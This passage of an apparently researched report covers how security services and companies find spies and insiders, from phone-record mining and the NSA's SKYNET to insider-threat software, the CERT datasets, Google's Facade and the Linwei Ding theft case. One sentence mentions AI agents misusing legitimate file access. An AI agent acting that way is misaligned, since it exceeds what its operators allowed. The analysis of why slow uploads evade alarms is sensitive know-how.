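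According to the newspaper, Hezbollah and Lebanon's internal security service had been using software to search phone records for alleged Israeli spies since 2007, and dozens of people had been arrested. The software could search billing and cell-tower records for hundreds of thousands of numbers and pick out phones used near an embassy, only once, or only for quick calls. An Associated Press report carried by Ynet describes the next step as "old-fashioned, shoe-leather detective work".

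It's less clear how Hezbollah found the CIA's informants. The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA cover blown in latest spy-versus-spy with Iran* says Hezbollah is believed to have used phone co-location, possibly with equipment that the United States had given Lebanon to trace the assassins of a former prime minister. Good Morning America attributes the exposure to two double agents and to Hezbollah's discovery of a restaurant where officers met several informants. Two former officials said the meetings took place at a Pizza Hut, but US officials denied this.

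Both accounts may be partly right. Double agents could have identified an officer or a meeting place, and phone records could then have shown who else went there. If so, the case is good evidence that phone analysis helps a service expand a lead, but weaker evidence that it can find a spy without one.

### SKYNET and the search for couriers

An NSA programme called SKYNET had the harder task of searching a whole population for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan. Like spies, couriers carry secret messages and try to look ordinary. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a 2012 presentation leaked three years later, describes searching phone records for patterns in people's travel, contacts and daily lives.

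According to the slides, which The Intercept published, the analysts tested the software using the phones of just seven known couriers. They held back one at a time, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the missing one among 100,000 random phones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. Adding phones from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers reduced this to 0.008%.

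Even such small percentages produce many false alerts in a search of 55 million phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that 0.18% would be about 99,000 people. At 0.008%, the figure is still 4,400. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the better version would find 50 of them, and only about 1% of the people it flagged would be couriers.

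The analysts could instead look only at the highest-ranked phones. When they ran the better version on all 55 million, 6 of the top 100 were phones that the NSA had already chosen to monitor, 46 times as many as random selection would give. This is encouraging for a tool that ranks leads, but it doesn't show how many of the six were couriers, because the NSA also monitored people for other reasons.

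Critics focused on how few examples the software had to learn from. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calls this "the big problem with little data". Jim Treinen, an executive at the security firm ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that such a small training set could make the results look too good. The seven couriers may also have shared habits peculiar to one network, in which case the software would miss a courier who worked differently.

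SKYNET flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. A journalist and a courier may visit the same towns and speak to the same people, and phone records alone don't show why. SC Magazine doubted the claim that the algorithm was killing thousands of innocent people, but a false label is still dangerous when it comes from an agency that helps choose military targets.

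Today's models would probably get more out of the same records, but they would face the same shortage of known cases.

### China's dashboards and a cartel's cameras

China seems to be building a system that would combine all five types of record. According to a New York Times report carried by The Japan Times (2023), Chinese intelligence officials told contractors during the pandemic that the cameras in Beijing's embassy district were not good enough. They wanted an AI program that would compile instant dossiers on people of interest from camera images, number plates, phone data and contacts, and analyse their behaviour. The report draws on internal memos, which are good evidence of what the officials wanted but not of whether they got it.

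More recently, in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, Zheng (2026) interviewed a cybersecurity researcher known as NetAskari, who had found an unsecured police dashboard on the web. It was a demonstration version designed for police in Zhangjiakou, a host city of the 2022 Winter Olympics, but it contained real data, including passport photographs and private phone numbers of nearly every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, among them NetAskari.

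The dashboard recorded which train seat a person took and when they passed through the face-recognition gates at a ski resort. It drew graphs of who knew whom, based on how often cameras recorded them together, and could alert police when a journalist tagged as "trackable" entered the area. A security service could use the same functions to follow intelligence officers and find their contacts.

NetAskari told Zheng that police no longer need to send two or three cars after a journalist. This is plausible, but a demonstration can't establish how often the system confuses two faces or draws a false connection. When such a database is left open to anyone on the internet, foreign intelligence services can also learn whom the police are watching.

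This kind of tracking does not require a powerful state. In 2018, a man connected to the Mexican drug cartel led by "El Chapo" told the FBI that the cartel had hired a hacker, who watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City. The hacker picked out an FBI official, obtained records of the official's calls and locations, and used the city's cameras to see whom the official met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used the information to intimidate potential informants and witnesses and, in some instances, to kill them.

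The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that some people in the FBI and CIA call this type of surveillance an "existential" threat. Its audit also criticises the FBI's response. A team of senior staff described the bureau's weaknesses only in general terms, even though the counterintelligence division had already found many specific ones. All employees now have to take a 45-minute course, but few of them receive the advanced training.

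### Will human spies become rare?

The Cipher Brief quotes the journalist David Ignatius as saying that human spies in the field "will become rare", mainly because data lasts. An officer may lose everyone following on foot, but hidden cameras still record the route. If a source collects a package a week later, cameras record that journey too. A service can search both recordings years afterwards, so an officer who made no mistakes on the day might still be caught.

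AI strengthens this argument by removing the need for people to watch the footage. Mulligan, the former CIA officer, accepts much of it. He writes that software could treat every person who passes close to an officer as a possible partner in a brush pass, identify them by face and immediately put them under surveillance. Small drones could follow an officer and cover every exit from a building. Until now only a few countries could regularly follow well-trained officers, because the work required several teams of people and vehicles.

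Mulligan nevertheless expects human sources to become more important. He argues that as AI makes satellite images and intercepted messages cheap, every government will have them, and they will give nobody much of an advantage. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models once made a few gamblers rich. Now every serious gambler has them, and the advantage comes from judgement that the models lack. For governments, it would come from knowing what a foreign leader intends to do, or from obtaining information on a computer with no outside connection.

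He also expects AI to flood electronic channels with fakes. If a country produced ten fake phone calls for every real one, eavesdroppers would struggle to tell which were real, and a human source could tell them. The source would have to be honest, though, and AI also makes it easier to fabricate reports. Mulligan thinks people will trust electronic messages less, so meeting in person and leaving packages for others to collect will become more useful.

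These are good reasons for governments to want human sources, but they don't make sources easier to recruit or keep safe. Ignatius's prediction is about how many spies will survive, and Mulligan's is about how valuable each will be. Both could be right, because scarcity often makes things more valuable. Mulligan notes that his argument is compatible with a fall in the total supply of human intelligence.

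They disagree more directly about whether surveillance can recognise a secret act. A rough calculation supports Mulligan's point about paper cups. Suppose people in a city drop 100,000 cups a day and one cup a month is a dead drop. A service that inspected every cup would check about 3 million to find one dead drop. If it knew of 50 officers who each dropped one cup a month, it would have only 50 to check. Mulligan therefore thinks that an officer's cover will matter more than ever, and that a traitor who handed over a list of trainee officers, as Harold Nicholson did when he sold names of CIA trainees to Moscow, could now do catastrophic damage.

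Stored footage weakens the cup example somewhat. Somebody has to pick up the cup, and apart from street cleaners, far fewer people pick up cups than drop them. A camera with a clear view of the spot might record the source picking it up, even if the officer looked natural dropping it. But the service would still need a reason to examine footage of that spot, and the best reason is that a known officer had been there.

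The dispute therefore depends largely on whether officers can keep their identities secret. Cover is getting harder to maintain. In a 2022 memo reproduced in its audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that data mining, facial recognition and hacking had made it "easier than ever" to identify FBI staff and operations. An officer posing as a consultant under a false name may have to explain an old photograph or a missing work history. Ignatius will probably be right about cities full of cameras if AI can expose most false identities. But if enough officers remain unknown, a security service will have trouble deciding whom to watch, even with very thorough surveillance.

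Past cases don't settle the matter. China Leadership Monitor notes that shortly before Xi Jinping came to power, the Chinese authorities reportedly broke up a significant network of American informants, some of them inside the Ministry of State Security. Foreign officers had recruited sources in one of the world's most closely policed countries, and then lost them. Governments keep quiet about the sources they still have, so the public hears mostly about failures. The two writers' backgrounds may also shape their views. Ignatius reached his after surveying AI intelligence start-ups, which sell surveillance technology, and Mulligan used to recruit sources for a living.

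The effects will also differ from country to country. An American officer in Beijing faces all of these systems, while a Chinese officer who wants to recruit an engineer in California faces far fewer and may not need to travel there. Xu Yanjun, for example, invited the GE engineer to Nanjing. AI may therefore make it harder for democracies to run sources in authoritarian states but do little to protect AI companies at home.

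### Innocent people and the law

An officer under diplomatic cover meets many people for legitimate reasons, including business people, academics, journalists and other parents at school. Searching for repeated encounters puts all of them under suspicion. The closer the cover job is to a real one, the more innocent contacts the officer will have.

The consequences depend on who is searching. In a democracy, an innocent contact may lose a security clearance or a visa without learning why. In China, Zheng reports, police who discover a journalist's source can call that person and intimidate them. A government that builds a system to watch intelligence officers can also easily use it on its critics. The Zhangjiakou dashboard, for example, recorded visits to "petition areas", where citizens bring complaints about officials.

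Democracies limit such searches by law, especially at home. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for US intelligence, said in 2013 that no intelligence agency was intentionally collecting bulk location data on mobile phones in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA's haul* (2013). But the NSA was collecting almost 5 billion location records a day abroad, although it had no reason to suspect most of the phones' owners.

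The court that authorises wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act relies heavily on what the FBI tells it, which has not always been accurate. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) reports that the inspector general examined 29 randomly chosen applications and found errors in all of them. An error doesn't necessarily make a wiretap unjustified, but judges can't weigh evidence properly if the application misstates it.

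Section 702 of the same surveillance law has allowed the government to collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans, without individual warrants. The FBI has been able to search this collection for an American's email address, also without a warrant. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the inspector general found fewer of these searches breaking the rules than before. The finding is encouraging, but it relies on the FBI's and Justice Department's own reviews. Critics also think the FBI should need a warrant even when its searches follow the rules.

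Rules written specifically for AI have become looser. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) explains that a memorandum signed on 5 June replaced one from the Biden administration that had banned some uses of AI in national security and required extra checks on others. The new one directs agencies to respect the law and civil liberties but, according to EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for stricter rules, gives them little guidance on how. Surveillance law and the constitution still apply, but they provide much less guidance than the old policy did on how accurate a system must be before an analyst acts on its results.

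Requiring evidence against a particular person before a search has a moral advantage, and it also saves investigators from having to check thousands of commuters. But a service may then overlook an intelligence officer whom nobody has reason to suspect.

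## Finding an insider in workplace records

A company keeps detailed records of what its employees do at work, though it can't search a city's cameras or phone networks. Its computers log sign-ins, messages and the files people open, download and print. Door badges show who entered a building and when, and the travel office knows which trips people booked. An insider who steals files usually leaves traces in some of these records, but honest colleagues' ordinary work leaves very similar traces.

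Methods for telling insiders from other employees range from one-line rules to language models that read the logs. The more complex methods can detect subtler signs, but there is very little evidence about how many real insiders any of them catch.

### Rules and comparisons

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as raising an alert whenever somebody emails a confidential file to a personal address. Rules are easy to explain and work well on behaviour that somebody anticipated, but they can produce many false alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested 29 fixed patterns on a simulated technology company with 200 staff. The patterns caught 73% of the attacks, which included break-ins as well as insider theft, but raised 4,640 false alerts a day. When limited to 100 false alerts a day, they caught 1%.

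Behavioural analytics software learns what is normal for a person or a group and flags departures from it, rather than applying a fixed limit. Suppose an engineer, Anna, downloads an average of about 20 files a day, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around that average) of 8. One Tuesday she downloads 60, which is five standard deviations above her average and looks alarming. But her team is about to release a product, and her colleagues averaged 35 downloads that day, with a standard deviation of 12.5. Anna's total is only two standard deviations above their average.

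Comparing employees with their own past behaviour makes theft look normal if they have been stealing since their first week, and new employees have no earlier records to compare. Comparing employees with their colleagues works badly for anyone whose job is different, such as the only person in a team who prepares files for an outside supplier.

### How the software builds a score

One odd event is seldom worth an analyst's time, so most systems add several together. *Dynamic Reasoning* has a simple way to do this. Each signal gets a raw score between 0 and 1, which the software reduces if the rule behind it fires often:

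weight = raw score / (1 + times the rule fires per day / 10)

It then updates the person's risk, which starts at 0:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

The software raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and at least two signals support it. The table applies these formulas to invented scores for Anna's Tuesday evening.

| What Anna did | Raw score | Rule fires per day | Weight | Risk so far | Possible innocent reason |
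|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in at 11 p.m. | 0.5 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | She spent the afternoon with a sick parent |
| Downloaded 60 files | 0.8 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.46 | The release is due on Friday |
| Opened another team's folder for the first time | 0.6 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.68 | She is covering for a colleague |
| Printed 40 pages | 0.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.76 | She checks long documents on paper |

Anna triggers an alert, but a risk of 0.76 doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that she is a thief. The formula treats the four signals as independent evidence, although one busy week could explain all of them. According to *HBEE* (2026), software could also mistake medical problems, family circumstances, a change of role or neurodivergence for signs of an insider. Some of these last for months or for life, so the same innocent person may keep triggering alerts.

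The system also halves each person's risk every six hours. If Anna had printed the pages twelve hours later, her risk would first have dropped to 0.17, and the printing would have raised it only to 0.38. This stops small oddities from adding up over a career, and it works for detecting fast break-ins. A company looking for thefts that last a year needs a second count that falls much more slowly.

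### Combinations, sequences and relationships

Anomaly detection analyzes many measurements at once. One common technique, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate one person's day from all the others. Unusual days take fewer splits. This can catch someone whose hours and downloads are each ordinary but rarely occur together, but it can't distinguish harmful rare combinations from harmless ones.

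Sequence models learn which actions usually follow which. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) arranges each employee's activity in order and trains the model only on harmless activity, so that anything it predicts badly stands out. Visiting a job site and using a USB stick are both common, but visiting a job site and then copying a lot of files to a USB stick is more suspicious.

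Other models build a graph that connects people to the computers, files and colleagues they deal with, and search it for unusual connections. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) combines such a graph with a sequence model. In *Dynamic Reasoning*, letting risk spread from one point in the graph to its neighbours raised the share of attacks found across several systems from 62% to 81%, with no more than ten false alerts a day. But some of the risk also spreads to innocent people who share a computer or a project with the suspect.

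### Language models that read logs

Researchers use language models in two main ways. They can train a model on written records of harmless working days and measure how badly it predicts the record of a new day. Or they can give a general-purpose model the logs and ask whether anything looks malicious.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RedChronos*, took the second approach, letting several models vote and giving more weight to those that had done well before. On one standard dataset, the system found 98.7% of malicious records and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless ones. It did slightly better on another. But on each dataset a single model got identical results, and it was a different model each time. The model that matched the system on the second dataset wrongly flagged 16.3% of harmless records on the first. A company that chose a model by its published results on one dataset could easily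 get worse results on its own records.

Language models can explain an alert in plain words, which saves the analyst time if the explanation is right. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) compared ten models on an invented company with three insiders. In one scenario, an attacker phones an employee and then signs in to that employee's account. All the models that scored well noticed the attack, but the weaker of these blamed the employee. Models with equally accurate verdicts also differed by a factor of about 100 in how often they flagged harmless activity.

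Looking inside the model doesn't settle why it raised an alert either. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) studied models trained to predict ordinary working days. Researchers often explain such a model's alerts by pointing to features, patterns of internal activity that are stronger on days of misuse. When Angdembay removed five of these features, the model became worse at predicting what people did, but the decline was no greater on days of misuse than on comparable normal days. The measured effect of removing features also depended on which other change to the model it was compared with. In 33 of 34 runs, a modest shift in how to choose that comparison reduced the effect by at least 58% or reversed it.

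Angdembay also found that the score partly reflected who the employee was. The daily records included a profile of the person's place in the organisation and simulated personality. When the score included this profile, the model ranked an insider's day of misuse above one of the same person's normal days 68% of the time. When the score used only behaviour, it did so 85% of the time.

### The data behind most of the results

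Most of these experiments use the CERT datasets, which Carnegie Mellon University created because companies rarely share real records of their staff. The datasets contain invented records of sign-ins, emails, file use, web visits and USB connections from 2010 and 2011, with scripted cases of theft and sabotage. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), the most widely used version, r4.2, has 32.8 million activities by 1,000 employees, including 7,316 malicious ones by 70 insiders. A larger version has 2,000 employees, including 99 insiders.

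The table compares results on r4.2, including those of two more systems built on language models. *Audit-LLM* (2024) divides the work among three AI agents, and *DMFI* (2025) trains a model on both the content of the logs and patterns of behaviour.

| Method | Scored by | Found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog, an older sequence model, as Li and colleagues report it | Activity | 71.5% | 33.5% of harmless activity |
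| *Audit-LLM*, as Li and colleagues report it | Activity | 95.8% | 3.7% of harmless activity |
| RedChronos | Activity | 98.7% | 2.2% of harmless activity |
| *DMFI* | Activity | 92.9% | 0.9% of harmless activity |
| Comparison with each person's past, in *Dynamic Reasoning* | Person | 89% | 291 a day |
| Several signals combined, in *Dynamic Reasoning* | Person | About half | 1.5 to 5.4 a day |
| Sequence model, in *Dynamic Reasoning* | Person | All | About 12,000 a day |

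The last three rows look much worse than the others mainly because they show the daily workload. Twelve thousand false alerts a day is twelve for every employee in the dataset. Li and colleagues, like *Audit-LLM* before them, kept fewer than 20,000 harmless samples. Their published rates imply that nearly a quarter of the test data was malicious, compared with about one activity in 4,500 in the full dataset. If RedChronos had the same error rates on all 32.8 million activities, it would raise about 720,000 false alerts, and its precision would fall from 93% to about 1%.

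Insiders are also unrealistically common in the data, making up 7% of the employees in r4.2, compared with 0.04% in the earlier example of a company with two human sources among 5,000 staff. Even so, there are too few examples of malicious activity for a model to learn from. One training set in *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* has 146,721 harmless stretches of activity and 84 malicious ones. For another dataset, the researchers kept only selected months for each known insider, which a company couldn't do without already knowing who its insiders were.

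Scoring software by the share of malicious acts it catches can understate or overstate how well it finds insiders. If it caught one act by each of the 70 insiders, it would find all of them but score only 1%. It could score much higher by catching hundreds of acts by a few busy thieves, while missing most of the insiders. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) therefore scores people as well as days. By linking different kinds of suspicious events, its system cut false alerts from about 80 a day to six while finding 81% of the insiders in the part of the data it used. About 58% of the people it flagged were insiders. However, the paper wrongly describes CERT as data from a real company.

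The invented employees may be the biggest problem. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) points out that CERT's creators generated harmless behaviour by random sampling, which makes it much more predictable than real office life. Software can then learn what is normal too easily and raise fewer false alerts than it would in a real office. *Chimera* (2025) tried to make the data more realistic by having language models play the employees. Flynt reports that existing detectors averaged 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on *Chimera*'s data, on a scale where 1 means no mistakes. *Chimera*'s data is still invented, so detectors could score even lower on real staff.

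### Tests on real staff

*Dynamic Reasoning* also tried its methods on 58 days of real sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of security testers posed as intruders. Limited to ten false alerts a day, the methods found the testers' activity only once. The test was hard because the software had only one kind of record to work with, but many companies' records are also incomplete.

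The best evidence from a working company comes from Google, whose own security staff describe its system in *Facade*. Google has used the system since 2018. The software represents each employee by their role, team, projects and meetings, and each document or database by who has used it before. It learns to place an employee and a file close together when that employee would be expected to use that file. An engineer who opens a colleague's design therefore gets a low suspicion score, while a salesperson who opens the same design may get a high one. The software needs no examples of theft, because its makers create mismatches for it to learn from by pairing people with files they never opened. It also ignores an odd event if several people with similar jobs did much the same thing at about the same time.

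Kantchelian and colleagues mixed simulated attacks into the real activity of Google's staff. They report that Facade could identify attackers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of employees a day, or fewer than ten people in a workforce of 100,000. For single events, the false-alert rate was as low as 0.0003%. At 10 million events a day, that would mean 30 false alerts, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 0.1%. They acknowledge that keeping false alerts this low means missing more attacks.

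These results are much better than any on CERT, and they come from real workplace activity. But the attacks were still simulated, and the researchers assumed that an insider would behave unlike other people in the same job. Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade uncovered several real malicious events within weeks of its launch, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company where some of Li's colleagues work, uses RedChronos on its own security logs. RedChronos cut the number of records staff had to review by about 90%. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't show how well the software finds insiders, because discarding 90% of the records at random would save as much work. Li and colleagues give no detection rate for real insiders.

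AI agents can also misuse legitimate access to files, and monitoring them similarly leaves analysts with false alerts to review. At the company described in *ADR* (2026), analysts judged 49% of the alerts false.

### Decoy files

A company can also plant decoy files that look valuable but that nobody needs for their job, such as a fake design for an unreleased chip. Only a snooper is likely to touch one, so the system raises an alert when somebody opens or copies it. Language models have made convincing decoys easy to write.

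Decoys are useful because they produce few false alerts. Suppose that in a year, five innocent people at the company of 5,000 open a decoy, and so does one of the two sources. One alert in six is then correct, compared with one in 29 for the software in the earlier example. Innocent people open decoys because they are curious, are new to the company or click on the wrong search result, so an alert still calls for a quiet check first. Decoys also need careful placing, because an engineer who mistakes a false design for a real one could waste weeks on it.

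Decoys work best against people who search files unrelated to their work, and do little against an insider who takes only the documents they use every day.

### Continuous vetting

The US government also watches staff with security clearances through records from outside the workplace. Investigators used to re-examine them every few years. Under continuous vetting, automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases, along with public records, for as long as a person holds a clearance. Through one part of the system, Rap Back, the FBI reports arrests in real time (ClearanceJobs, *DCSA is Expanding Rap Back Enrollment Population*). In February 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) began extending Rap Back to more contractors' staff. DCSA (2026) calls the wider change a shift to a continuous framework.

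About 948,000 contractor employees were in the programme by September 2026, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, according to ExecutiveGov. That puts total enrolment near 3.8 million. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, which draws on official reports, gives a rate of about 1.13 new alerts needing action per 100 people per quarter. If that rate applied to everyone enrolled, there would be about 43,000 such alerts each quarter.

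These alerts cover trouble of every kind, and most of them probably concern arrests or debts. Continuous vetting can catch someone who goes bankrupt a month after a background check, which could once go unnoticed for years. It is much less likely to expose a source who pays the bills and stays out of court. The alerts can also harm innocent people. ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved alerts have stopped some employees from moving to new posts.

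### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes in unusual detail what he took and what Google's records showed. It is the prosecution's account, but a jury later found that he had stolen the files.

On 21 May 2022 Ding began copying text from internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents covered Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card.

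Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company. The table shows what information was available to Google's security team and when they noticed it.

| Date | What happened | Where it might have shown up | When Google noticed |
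|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account | Network logs | 29 December 2023 |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stayed in China, where he met investors | Sign-in locations and badge records | The indictment gives no date |
| 24 November 2023 | He presented his own company to investors in Beijing | Public sources | 29 December 2023 |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploaded more files, from China, to a second account | Network logs | By 8 December 2023 |
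| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | A colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in America | Door cameras, or badge records compared with sign-ins | About 29 December 2023 |

When a Google investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and didn't mention the earlier uploads. He kept his network access, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned of his presentation in Beijing, cut off his access and searched his past activity. Google first discovered the earlier uploads in that search, 19 months after they began.

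In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the trade-secret counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026) and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

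On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)), and Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). He remains convicted of stealing trade secrets as an insider, but nobody has proved that he worked for a foreign state.

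### What might have caught him sooner

Google's logs held evidence of Ding's uploads from the first day. He uploaded about a thousand files in a little under a year, or about three a day, too few to trigger most alarms for sudden bulk copying. Google would probably have had the best chance of catching him by keeping a running total, over many months, of what each employee sent to personal accounts. Comparing Ding's activity with his own past might have worked in the first weeks, before the uploads became part of his normal behaviour. Comparing him with his colleagues could have worked for longer, provided that few of them used personal accounts in the same way.

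Sequence models might have detected the repeated copying, converting and uploading if the laptop recorded all three steps. Facade was already running at Google, but it looks for people who open things that don't fit their job. Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres, so much of his reading would have looked normal. Facade might have flagged the detailed chip specifications, since he worked on software.

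Google also had a rule that could have flagged the false badge scans. It raises an "Impossible Location Signal" when someone's badge opens a door in one place while their account signs in from another. The indictment doesn't state whether the rule raised an alert in December.

All of this is easier to see in hindsight. If 1% of a workforce of 100,000 sends files to personal accounts for harmless reasons, a rule that flags such transfers produces 1,000 people to check. But this base-rate problem had largely gone by 8 December, when Google had identified one employee who had definitely uploaded confidential files while in China. If Google had searched his earlier uploads that day, it would probably have uncovered the whole theft. The search might also have kept the files off his own computer. By the Justice Department's account of the trial, he downloaded them there less than two weeks before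 he resigned, and so after the interview. A language model could summarise 18 months of one person's logs in minutes, and an analyst could check the summary against the originals.

### What the records miss

Ding left evidence because he copied documents, but a researcher who explains a training method from memory, over dinner or on a private phone, leaves no trace in the company's logs.

Some theft looks the same as ordinary work in a company's records. If an engineer has to read a design on Monday to do the job, the log is the same whether or not the engineer describes the design to an intelligence officer on Friday. Even a better model couldn't tell the two cases apart from the log, so the company would need other evidence, such as a colleague's report or a warning from the FBI.

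Access records can still help after a company discovers that a secret has leaked, because they show who could have known it. If 50 people read the document or attended the meeting, the company can narrow its search from 5,000 people to those 50, though 49 or even all 50 of them may be innocent.

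## From an alert to a proven case

A list of 50 people who knew a leaked secret, or an alert about one employee, gives investigators somewhere to start but doesn't prove that anyone is guilty. Investigators still have to rule out innocent explanations and find evidence that would convince a court, preferably without warning the suspect. AI speeds up much of this work, but it also makes evidence easier to fake, so investigators have to check more carefully where their evidence came from.

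### The first days

When late-night downloads and printing by Anna, the imaginary engineer, trigger an alert, the analyst should first preserve the evidence, because companies delete logs on a schedule and a worried employee can wipe a laptop. The analyst copies the records and calculates a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file. The chain of custody, a written list of everyone who has handled the copies, shows a court who could have tampered with them.

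Before looking any further, the analyst writes down the innocent explanations: Friday's release, a colleague on leave, a sick parent. People who have settled on one explanation tend to see every new fact as support for it. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst who studied such mistakes, advised colleagues to compare several explanations and look for facts that contradict each one. Anna's late sign-in fits theft, a deadline and a sick parent about equally well, so it is almost useless as evidence. Finding that no colleague was on leave would be more useful, because it would rule out one of the innocent explanations.

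The quickest and least intrusive checks should come first. The analyst can look up the release date and the leave calendar in minutes without Anna noticing. If doubts remain, the analyst should then check whether any files left the company, which means looking at more of her activity. Asking her manager is riskier, since the manager may never quite trust her again, so it comes later, and an interview comes last.

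Quick checks can greatly shorten the list of people flagged. The software at the company of 5,000 flagged about 52 people, including an average of 1.8 of the two sources. If checking calendars and project plans cleared 80% of the innocent people, about 12 names would remain, and about 15% of them would be sources, up from 3.5%. This assumes that the check never clears a real source, which is optimistic, because a source may also have a deadline that seems to explain the flagged activity.

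Few people should know about the inquiry, perhaps a security investigator, a lawyer and whoever retrieves the logs. A rumour can ruin an innocent employee's career or alert a guilty employee. Sometimes the spy is among the investigators. In the late 1980s the FBI asked Robert Hanssen, one of its counterintelligence agents, to study whether Moscow had a source inside the bureau, when he was that source himself. A company should therefore record who opens the case file, and be able to run an inquiry without involving its head of security.

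If a serious crime or a foreign connection looks plausible, the company should call the authorities before anyone confronts the suspect, because nobody can undo a clumsy interview. But the company then loses some control, since agents may want the suspect left in place for weeks and the case may become public.

### What to do with a suspect

Watching a suspect is the best choice when investigators need more evidence or want to know who else is involved. When the FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000, it gave him a new job at headquarters and an assistant, Eric O'Neill, who was secretly reporting on him. A few months later, agents arrested Hanssen just after he left a package for the Russians under a footbridge. A suspect may keep passing on secrets while being watched, so watching works best when investigators can control what the suspect sees.

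Confronting the suspect can clear up a misunderstanding in an hour, and guilty people sometimes confess. But those who don't will now know they are under suspicion. Google questioned Linwei Ding about his uploads and then left his network access in place for three more weeks. A company that confronts somebody over something this serious should suspend their access at the same time.

Dismissing a suspect ends their access the same day and requires much less proof than a trial, especially in the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff for almost any lawful reason. It doesn't recover anything the suspect has already taken or memorised. Dismissal also makes it harder to find out who received the secrets, and the suspect may go on to spy on another employer.

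Prosecution can punish a spy, deter others and expose a foreign service's methods. But it is slow and public, and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Turning a source into a double agent can reveal what the other side wants to know and how it communicates, but only a government service should try it. The source has already deceived one employer, and the operation fails if the foreign service notices that the source has been turned.

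Many leads never become proven cases. An engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times that a woman had approached him at a gym in New York and later suggested lunch near his hotel, according to IANS's summary of the newspaper's investigation. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. That assessment is enough to warn his colleagues about her, but a conviction would require stronger evidence.

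### Where AI helps and where it misleads

A language model can combine badge records, sign-ins, travel bookings and messages into one timeline in minutes. It can translate messages that would otherwise wait for a linguist, and it can flag two spellings of an Arabic or Chinese name that may belong to the same person. This work once took up much of an investigator's time. Doing it faster also lets investigators clear innocent suspects sooner.

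The same tools sometimes invent things. Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and her colleagues found in 2024 that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription software, had made up whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the audio clips they tested. Newer software is probably better, but a single invented sentence could make an innocent person sound guilty. Each entry in an AI-made timeline should link to the original record, and a person should read or listen to every original the case depends on.

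People can also trust a score too much. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, a crime he had not committed. Face-recognition software had matched an old driving-licence photograph of him to blurry footage from the shop. A security contractor who had seen the footage, but not the theft itself, then picked him out of a set of photographs. This was weak confirmation, because the software had searched for somebody who resembled the thief, and a person comparing the pictures was likely to make the same mistake. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people because of face recognition alone, or because of a photo line-up based directly on it.

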